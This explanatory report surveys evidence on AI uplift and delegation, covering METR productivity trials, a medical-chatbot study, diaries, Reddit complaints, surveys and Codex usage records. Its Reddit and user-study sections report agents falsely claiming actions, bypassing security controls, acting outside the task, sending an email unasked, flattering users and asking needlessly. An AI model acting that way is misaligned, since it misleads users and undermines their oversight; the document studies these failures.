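Anson Ho gave up on Claude's article after two rounds of comments, but nobody knows how long a similar article would have taken without Claude. To find out whether an assistant saves time, researchers have to compare the same kind of work with and without it. They call the difference AI makes to a person's speed or output "uplift". The most convincing way to measure uplift is to choose at random who uses the AI, or on which tasks, because then nothing else should differ systematically between the two groups.

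### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran an experiment of this kind with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each task went like this:

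1. The developer listed a real job that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and split anything that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long the job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. If so, they could use any tool they liked, or none. If not, they could use no generative AI at all.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it to the project for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time.

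Earlier studies in real workplaces had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can go up without anyone getting more done. In this study, developers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so access to AI could not influence the definition. Each developer also worked both with and without access to AI, so differences in skill largely cancelled out.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After correcting for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts made before the coin flip.

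The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, a developer would forecast 76 minutes with it and actually spend 119. To believe that AI had saved 20%, they would have to think the job would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Outside experts were no more accurate, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

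The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even after months of using it. This is a reason to be cautious about self-reports such as METR's May 2026 survey, in which technical workers estimated the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

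### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it instead, and were idle somewhat more often. They spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

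The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and old, and developers said that AI coped badly with them.
- Too much of the AI's output was unusable.
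- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The evidence for each is only suggestive, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few tasks per group. Together, though, they describe a person who starts with an unusually large advantage over the assistant. A developer who has made 1,500 changes to a program can often fix a bug in less time than it takes to explain it. The choral society's office manager knows her member list in the same way, but she couldn't write the merging script herself, so working without the agent would be much slower for her.

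The researchers said AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They cited an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up when developers built a very basic web server. That task needs no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

### Objections to the slowdown

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the common objection that the developers were slower because they didn't know how to use the tools, though it can't rule out that people get much better after several hundred hours.

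Another possible explanation is that the developers produced more with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use it, which may reflect more thorough work or just wordier code. If the extra code had value, comparing only the times is unfair to AI. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation would predict. Some also found working with AI less tiring, a real benefit that the hours don't measure.

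The strongest reason not to generalise is that the estimate is imprecise and comes from 16 people doing one kind of work. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which only just excludes no effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between them as much as effects vary in medicine and economics. The results could plausibly range from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%.

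The trial gives decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down in early 2025, but little evidence about anyone else. It gives stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even if the true effect was zero, they still believed AI had cut their working time by 20%.

### The follow-up and its missing data

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

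If the explanations from 2025 were right, the new group should have gained more, because it included people working on smaller and newer projects. Its estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference is very weak evidence against those explanations.

METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This distorted the results in several ways:

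| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers with the highest hopes for AI refused to take part | Too low |
| Developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI | Too low |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals | Too low |
| Some tasks assigned to the no-AI side never got finished | Probably too low |
| Developers did other work while agents were running | Could go either way |
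| The quality of the finished work differed between the two sides | Could go either way |

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out a few such jobs can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 4% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The measured saving in total time is 21% if the developer submits all ten tasks, but 4% if they hold back the last two.

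The first trial showed that guesses like "20 hours by hand" are unreliable, so METR can't correct its estimate by asking people how much AI would have sped up the missing tasks.

Unfinished tasks probably bias the result in the same direction. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers mostly abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

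When developers run several agents at once, it is hard to say how long a task took. For example, an agent might work for 40 minutes while the developer spends ten of them instructing and checking it and the other 30 on something unrelated. Reporting 40 minutes makes the agent look slow, while reporting ten counts the other 30 as time saved, which is fair only if the unrelated work went as well as usual. METR doesn't say which error was more common.

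People also choose different work when they have agents. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* separates three measures that can differ: uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a job takes 20 hours by hand but is worth only five hours of the developer's time. Without AI, the developer would skip it. An agent does it in two hours, which saves 18 hours on the task but leaves the developer only three hours better off.

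To get around these problems, METR considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive trials. It also considered having each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more people would refuse, and comparing a few dozen developers gives less precise results than comparing hundreds of tasks. Its other options were to give everyone the same task or to use existing records, as it did with 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code.

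### Eight hours with an older or a newer model

METR tried the last option in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which it published on 30 November 2026. It randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use).

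Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design solves several of the earlier problems. Participants don't choose the task, so they can't hold back the ones that suit AI best. A computer can time the finished script, which leaves less room for disagreement about quality. The limit applies only to active human time, so time a participant spends on something else while the agent runs doesn't count toward the eight hours. The session is also long enough for a bad early decision to cause trouble later, which makes the pilot closer to extended joint work than METR's two-hour tasks were.

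The figure of 1.8 compares working with Fable 5 to working with Opus 4.6, not to working alone. If people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as they would have alone, people with Fable 5 would work about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, people with Fable 5 would work 1.8 times as fast as they would alone.

The speed-up also doesn't measure how much better the final scripts were. Most optimisation gets harder as it goes on, because people find the easy improvements first. If the Opus 4.6 group cuts a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours, and the Fable 5 group reaches 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speed-up is 1.8 whether the second group then gets down to 18 minutes or to 8 minutes.

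The biggest limitation is the choice of task. Running time is a clear goal that people and agents can check as often as they like, and models tend to do best on tasks with such goals. METR also released the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main publications. A first run on a single task can't show how large the gain is in research generally.

The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a broader study, in which engineers would work through a fixed set of tasks with each new model. Researchers would compare their times with estimates of how long the tasks would take by hand. The post estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost around $10,000 per model.

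That is cheap by the standards of AI companies, and it would produce a series of comparable results instead of occasional studies of outdated tools. The estimates are the weak point, since nobody would do the tasks by hand. Errors in them would make the total uplift wrong but would affect every model alike, so the comparison between models would still be valid. The tasks are also rather short. At an average of one hour, even with AI, they would miss many of the problems that build up over an afternoon.

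### When people lower a model's score

In an experiment on medical advice, people using AI did far worse than the same AI on its own. Comparing two groups of people who both use AI can't show what the people contribute.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, listed the medical conditions they thought relevant, and decided what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

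When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one and were clearly better at naming a condition.

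The data come from August to October 2024, so these percentages can't be used to judge current models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether the people using them would benefit. The experiment is more useful for showing where information got lost, because the researchers could trace it through the conversations.

The first loss of accuracy came before the models gave any advice. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, down from 95% when they had the full description. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. People without medical training may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask them questions.

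The second loss was larger. The right condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in less than 34.5% of final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of them were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring exaggerates this second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed in it was right, and wrong ones weren't penalized. Someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69% without understanding the situation any better. The choice of action doesn't have this problem because each participant could choose only one. The gap there was much smaller, roughly 12 points or a little more, and it wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3.

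The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model advised one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In a few conversations, though, the participant noticed that the model was going wrong and corrected it.

Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent these losses. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than both groups.

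Delegated office work has similar weak points. The office manager never mentioned the notes column, and if the agent had warned her about couples who share an email address, she might have missed the warning. An agent can partly make up for what a user leaves out by reading the files itself, whereas a chatbot can't examine the patient. Making sure the user receives the information they need is harder. In ShellBench, agents often found that information but left it out of their answer.

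### Tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted how well people did with the models. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across models and scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did.

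Simulated patients were only a little more informative. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and talk to each model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their results weakly predicted which actions real people would choose and didn't predict which conditions real people would name.

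This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as τ-bench, which also use a language model to play the user. GPT-4o was poor at imitating people by today's standards, and a newer model might do better. But a simulated user who describes everything clearly and reads every reply will hide the losses this experiment found, so researchers would need to compare simulated users with real people before relying on them.

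The participants weren't real patients either. They received £2.25 each and read about symptoms they didn't have. Someone who is ill can notice and describe things a written scenario leaves out, and has far more reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. The experiment can't show which of these differences would matter more.

### Effects that take months to appear

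Random assignment gives these experiments an advantage over other evidence about users. If chance decides which tasks allow AI, and those tasks take longer, then the permission to use AI caused the difference, within the margin of error. Permission is not the same as use. In METR's first trial, developers didn't use AI in 16% of the recorded tasks where they were allowed to. The result is therefore more relevant to an employer deciding whether to allow AI than to a developer deciding whether to use it on a particular bug.

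But the same random assignment can hide effects that spread from one task to the next. If AI leaves a project's code harder to understand, or the developer who relies on it gradually loses their understanding of the program, later tasks will take longer, including those the developer does by hand. METR's comparison can't detect this slowdown because it affects tasks done with and without AI equally. The comparison would also miss a benefit that carries over, such as better documentation. To measure such effects, researchers would have to keep some people entirely without AI for months, which hardly any developer would now accept.

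Short experiments also give people little time to learn what to delegate. Users can gain a lot from learning which tasks an agent reliably gets right, even if the model doesn't improve, but nobody can learn this in a single eight-hour session on one script.

Errors can also surface long after measurement ends. METR's developers stopped counting their time on a task once it had passed review. At the choral society, an experiment that ended the day after the newsletter went out would record a tidy list and an afternoon saved, but miss the deleted member.

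## What users report in diaries, recollections and surveys

Researchers also ask users how their work with AI has gone, because users can report on it months after most experiments have ended. The answers depend a lot on when and how researchers ask.

### Four ways of asking

In a diary study, participants write a short entry soon after each use of a tool, or once a day, for days or weeks. The choral society's office manager might write on Wednesday that she spent ten minutes explaining the job and 25 checking the list, then add in February that a member was missing from it. In a version called experience sampling, researchers prompt people through their phones during the day. According to *momenTUM* (2026), this suits things like mood and sleep, which keep changing and which people describe poorly afterwards.

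In a recollection, the user describes the work later, from memory. If an interviewer asked the office manager in June about problems with the agent, she would probably describe the missing member and forget the 25 minutes. She would write a forum post only if she felt annoyed or pleased enough. In a survey, many people answer the same questions, including those with nothing remarkable to report, but the answers are usually brief. She might tick "saved time" and "needed minor edits".

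Diaries depend least on memory, but keeping one is a chore. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that five of the 24 participants withdrew from its 14-day study of an AI companion. If people quit because a tool isn't helping them, the remaining entries will make it look better than it is. Keeping a diary may also lead people to check the work more carefully than they normally would. Entries also can't include mistakes that people haven't noticed yet.

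### Few diaries cover delegated work

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published study in which a sizeable group of people delegated hours of work to agents and kept a diary about it for several weeks. Similar studies exist for other uses of AI, so the method is practical. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 people wrote 587 entries over four weeks about asking chatbots health questions. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) made an entry every time they used a model, but only for four days. The closest workplace study is *Dear Diary* (2024), a three-week randomised trial of coding tools that are now well out of date. Every day, participants rated their productivity and described what they had done, and those without AI said how they might have used it.

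In one large set of diaries, mistakes surfaced late. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 entries by 207 Swedish students who built an app in teams over eight weeks. Most used chatbots such as ChatGPT, not agents. Some students added code they didn't understand, and it worked until a later stage of the project required changes to it. Others couldn't tell that an answer was wrong until the program failed. Ahmad points out that the students who most needed to check the AI's work were the least able to do so.

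The diaries can't show how large this delayed drawback is, because there was no comparison group without AI and Ahmad doesn't count how many students had each problem. Students wrote only three entries each on average, so they also had to rely on memory for the long gaps between entries.

*Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a diary study of agent users. Five blind or low-vision people with technical experience used a coding agent to build phone tools that describe the camera's view. Two took part for two months and the other three for one. They had a short interview each week and wrote an entry whenever they finished a tool or gave up on it. Together they made 37 tools and asked for 68 rounds of changes.

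One participant had a tool for spotting cars that was accurate but slow, and asked the agent to speed it up. The agent switched to a faster, less capable vision model, and accuracy became very poor. The participant had wanted everything else to stay the same. Another participant had no success with any of his five tools in the first month, when he mostly dictated whatever came to mind. Later he wrote a careful request for a tool to find his Uber, and that tool became his most successful.

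All five participants co-wrote the study, and they wrote each entry after finishing a tool, so the entries are partly recollections. Their experiences illustrate how delegation can go wrong and how people learn, but a sample of five technically skilled people is too small and too narrow to show how common either is.

### Personal logs

Some people keep detailed records of their own work with agents. The most thorough recent example is *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, by Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026). One of them, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks building a system that makes slides and other teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. Claude wrote the code, and the professor read almost none of it.

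The professor wrote 88 notes during the work, and the group compared them with the project's 18,662 recorded code changes. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, the professor added an automatic check or redesigned the program to make the mistake impossible. By the end, the project had 2.75 lines of tests, checks, documentation and agent tools for every line of the product. Human time still accounted for about $50,000 of the $60,000 total cost.

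The system worked, but some users reported documents that passed accessibility checkers but no longer meant the same thing as the originals. The log is good evidence that an expert who supervises agents full-time for weeks can build something large without reading the code. It doesn't show how much time the agents saved, because nobody built the same system without them. It also covers only what the professor thought worth recording.

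People who study their own tools have a reason to judge them favorably. In *The interpreter as developer* (2026), one person was the developer, user and researcher of the same system, and tried to limit this bias by checking the account against timestamped logs and including failures. For *VisionClaw* (2026), four researchers wore smart glasses connected to their own agent in daily life, and software recorded every command and response. Such records correct faulty memories, but someone still has to decide which results count as good.

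Older logs of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, show how much a verdict can depend on when the log ends. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described 20 tasks they gave it at the research company Answer.AI. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Their first two attempts succeeded, and they would have recommended Devin if they had published then. Only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded.

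With only 20 tasks, the true success rate on similar work could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 38%. Husain and colleagues were more troubled that they couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, and that they spent so much time trying to rescue the ones that failed.

Another engineer's opinion of Devin improved within months. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer considered $500 a month a good investment but still complained that AI failed whenever a task became slightly more complex. Those views could both hold if the engineer had learned to delegate only simple jobs. Devin had probably improved too, and the blog posts can't separate the two explanations. Neither log is evidence about the coding agents of late 2026.

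### What people complain about on Reddit

The largest collection of complaints covers a much more recent period. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Neville and Laban, another member of the group, had also worked on the document-editing benchmark DELEGATE-52.

They looked for delegation failures, where an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They left out posts about an agent that couldn't do the task, along with general complaints, service outages, success stories and advertisements. The results therefore cover a different kind of failure from the one most benchmarks measure. An agent that honestly tries to fix a bug and fails would lose marks on a benchmark but wouldn't count here.

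The researchers built a first list of categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for anything missing. They ended up with 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then sorted all the posts and found 6,623 reports of failures in 4,367 of them:

| Group | Share of reports | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running without progress (15.4%), using far more time or money than the task needs (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
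| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), leaving the agreed plan (11.5%), making an unsuitable plan (1.8%), sticking to a plan after circumstances change (0.5%) |
| False accounts | 17.3% | Claiming actions not taken (10.3%), misdescribing files or surroundings (3.2%), misdescribing its own tools (3.1%), misdescribing a source (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%), taking a serious step without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), asking unnecessarily (1.2%), leaving its assigned role (0.8%), misusing sub-agents (0.6%) |
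| Manner towards the user | 6.8% | Unjustified confidence (3.6%), agreeing with the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), judging its own work too generously (0.5%) |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | |
| Appearing to succeed without doing what the user wanted | 1.9% | |

The four most common categories make up half of the reports. In one example of a false account, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one hadn't changed, an error that someone who trusted the message would have missed.

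These percentages don't measure how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks went well without anyone posting about them, and failures that users don't notice mostly go unreported. In an invented example, agents make a false claim in 200 jobs and get stuck in a loop in 50. Users discover every loop but only one false claim in ten, and they post about the same share of each kind of failure they discover. Loops then appear on the forum 2.5 times as often as false claims, although false claims are four times as common.

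The model's sorting also adds some error. When checked against human readers, it was rarely wrong when it marked something as a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures. It missed nearly 40% in some categories and almost none in others, so small differences between the reported percentages mean little.

The share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months, while the share about stopping and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer jobs, which have more room for wasted time. That seems plausible, but because the shares add up to 100%, a drop in complaints about ignored instructions would raise the share of every other kind even if those complaints were no more frequent. The share about stopping and resources could also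 rise if more posts came from people who run small models on their own computers, because they complain more about agents that get stuck.

### What people remember and what they recognise

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026 to learn which failures they had experienced. Nearly half were software engineers and about a third were researchers. Participants first described from memory a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Each then read short stories illustrating five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them.

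Of the 73, 36 recalled a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 categories. When participants read the stories, each category was familiar to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about flattery and excessive apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it from memory. Across the categories, how often people recalled a failure was essentially uncorrelated with how many recognised it (−0.06).

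The nine missing categories are weak evidence of poor memory. If 36 people each picked one of 23 categories at random, they would miss about five categories on average, and more if some were much more common than others. The lack of correlation is stronger evidence that asking for an example doesn't reveal what happens most often. People who have to name one failure probably choose one that made them angry or wasted a day of their time.

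How often people complained about a problem on Reddit was no better a guide to how common it was among the 73 users (the correlation was 0.03). Only 1.4% of the complaints were about models agreeing with the user against the evidence, but 15 of the 17 people asked about this had experienced it. Running without progress was the most common complaint on Reddit, and 11 of the 17 people asked about it had experienced it.

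These figures are also rough, since 11 positive answers from 17 people are consistent with a true share anywhere from 38% to 86%. The answers also don't distinguish people who met a problem once from those who met it every day. Although a story can help people remember an event, they still can't report a false claim they never discovered.

### Serious failures that are hard to notice

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious categories as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing a security control scored 4.2 out of 5 for seriousness, while an agent misdescribing its own tools, such as saying it can't send email when it can, scored 1.8. Participants also judged several other authority failures, and claims of actions the agent hadn't taken, to be both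 serious and hard to notice.

This pattern is worrying for anyone who plans to supervise an agent by waiting for something to look wrong, but it may partly reflect inexperience. People who had never experienced a failure rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had, and only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it. Rare failures would tend to be rated as serious and hard to notice even if they were neither. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because experience made a difference of less than one point, while average seriousness ratings ranged over more than two. Nobody tested whether participants would actually have missed the failures.

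The ratings are also a poor measure of how much work it takes to supervise an agent. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and began reviewing every change before accepting it, but rated the failure only slightly serious. People who had experienced a failure were generally more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to cope, or those who couldn't may have stopped using agents and so weren't in a study of frequent users.

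Mittal and colleagues then looked at which failures researchers were studying. They found 214 signs of research activity, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops, but only 20 dealt with agents working on a user's behalf. Exposure of private information has an established field of research, but there is no agreed name for an agent running without making progress.

### Regret after a successful task

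People can also be unhappy with an agent that did the job well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. All the students knew chatbots, but few had much experience with agents. They rated each task from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
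|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which means regretting that an agent took a step the user wouldn't have authorised, even if it did so competently. The students were much less bothered about the assignment check. A mistake there could have had worse consequences, but they could look at the answer before submitting anything.

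One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have paused first. The agent had followed the instruction but missed an expectation the student hadn't stated. A grader that only checked for a suitable email in the sent folder would have passed the agent.

The email also got the lowest success rating, so the quality of the work may explain some of the dissatisfaction. Unlike the other tasks, an email can't be taken back, is read by another person, and affects the sender's reputation. The study can't separate these effects. The students used made-up documents and a test email account, so it is also hard to know whether they would have felt more strongly about a message to a real professor, or would just have asked to see a draft.

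OpenClaw also saved a copy of the schedule as a file without telling anyone, and eight students commented on this. The schedule was useful and the file did no harm, but people who discover one unannounced change may reasonably wonder what else the agent has changed.

### Praise from first-time users

An agent can also earn high ratings for work that people wouldn't use. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use the agents Manus and OpenAI's Operator for the first time. Each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides for a talk. Shome and colleagues chose tasks they knew the agents could do.

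The participants had five main kinds of difficulty:

- They didn't know what the agents could do or how to ask for it.
- The agents expected passwords and trust before showing they were competent.
- Some people wanted to shape the work as it went along, and the agents mostly rushed ahead.
- Writing a complete request was hard, and the agents' progress reports were too long to follow.
- The agents didn't recognise when they were stuck.

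One participant described a gap in which the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". This happened with the notes column at the choral society.

Even so, people liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire, making slides with Manus scored 90.6 out of 100, which counts as "best imaginable". Yet in almost every case the person wasn't ready to present the slides, usually because they had too much text or poor pictures. Both results can be true because the questionnaire measures the experience of using a product, not whether the result is good enough. Novelty probably also raised the scores.

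Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website or themselves. OpenAI has since retired Operator as a separate product, so the error rate is out of date, but people who don't notice a failure will still leave it out of their ratings.

### Surveys of people at work

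METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including academics, founders and managers as well as engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. On one of these questions, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

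There are reasons to lower these estimates besides METR's first trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

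*Atria Dawn* (2026), an AI developer's report on its own research staff, contains even more favourable answers. Employees said a third of their tasks would have been infeasible without AI. They may be right, but the company has an interest in a favourable answer, and nobody tried doing the tasks without AI.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives a more representative picture. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July, using a panel that it recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI weighted the answers to match the country's workforce. One in five respondents said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

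Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the task, and on 53% when it did most or all of it. People may hand over whole tasks only where AI already does well, so this doesn't show that delegating more saves more time. About one task in six took longer than before, regardless of how much of it AI did. On some of these tasks, workers may have spent the extra time doing better work.

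Workers used 66% of the AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI usually creates more work than it saves. However, most respondents used AI for only part of a task, so the survey covers much drafting and summarising but little work that an agent does alone for hours. Epoch AI also warns that the amount of editing doesn't measure quality. People may leave output alone because it is good or because they haven't checked it properly.

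Some public praise may also be advertising. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a post saying that an agent had cut eight hours of weekly work to 45 minutes. The post credits a product called "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)", and another quoted post recommends the product under the same name. A reader can't tell whether these posts are advertisements or come from two satisfied customers.

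Honest praise can also come too early, as the office manager's would have if a survey had reached her before February.

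## Usage records and case reports from long deployments

A company that sells an AI agent keeps a record of every request its customers make, so it can study delegation without relying on anyone's memory. These records cover far more people than a diary study could, and they include the dull jobs that nobody mentions in a forum post. But they rarely show how the work turned out, because the session has usually ended by the time the user opens the finished file, sends the newsletter or finds that a member was left out.

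### Day-long requests to Codex

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. In December 2025, 2.1% of the individual users they sampled made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who made a request that would take such a person at least an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

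A language model estimated these times from what users had typed. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn only from people who let OpenAI train on their data.

The study counts requests and doesn't measure whether the agent fulfilled them, so a user who asked for a day's work and got back something useless counts the same as one who got what they wanted. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* described some requests as estimated to "save" more than an hour of work, but the model estimated only the size of each job.

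The share can also rise just because people use Codex more. If one request in 500 is a day-long job, someone who makes ten requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 150 has a 26% chance. If all users were alike, the average number of hour-long requests per user would have risen about 2.8 times, and the number of day-long requests about 14 times. More use alone would have raised both by the same factor, so this rough check suggests that people did start handing over bigger jobs. But users vary enormously, and if a few heavy users make most of the requests, extra use could explain more of the rise.

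The users also changed. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, and it grew fastest among people who weren't developers, though they were still a small minority. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* puts the share of ordinary consumers who use such tools below 1%, compared with 17% inside companies.

OpenAI owns the data, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School and David Holtz of Columbia worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI. That matters less because the study reports simple counts and makes no claim about how well Codex works.

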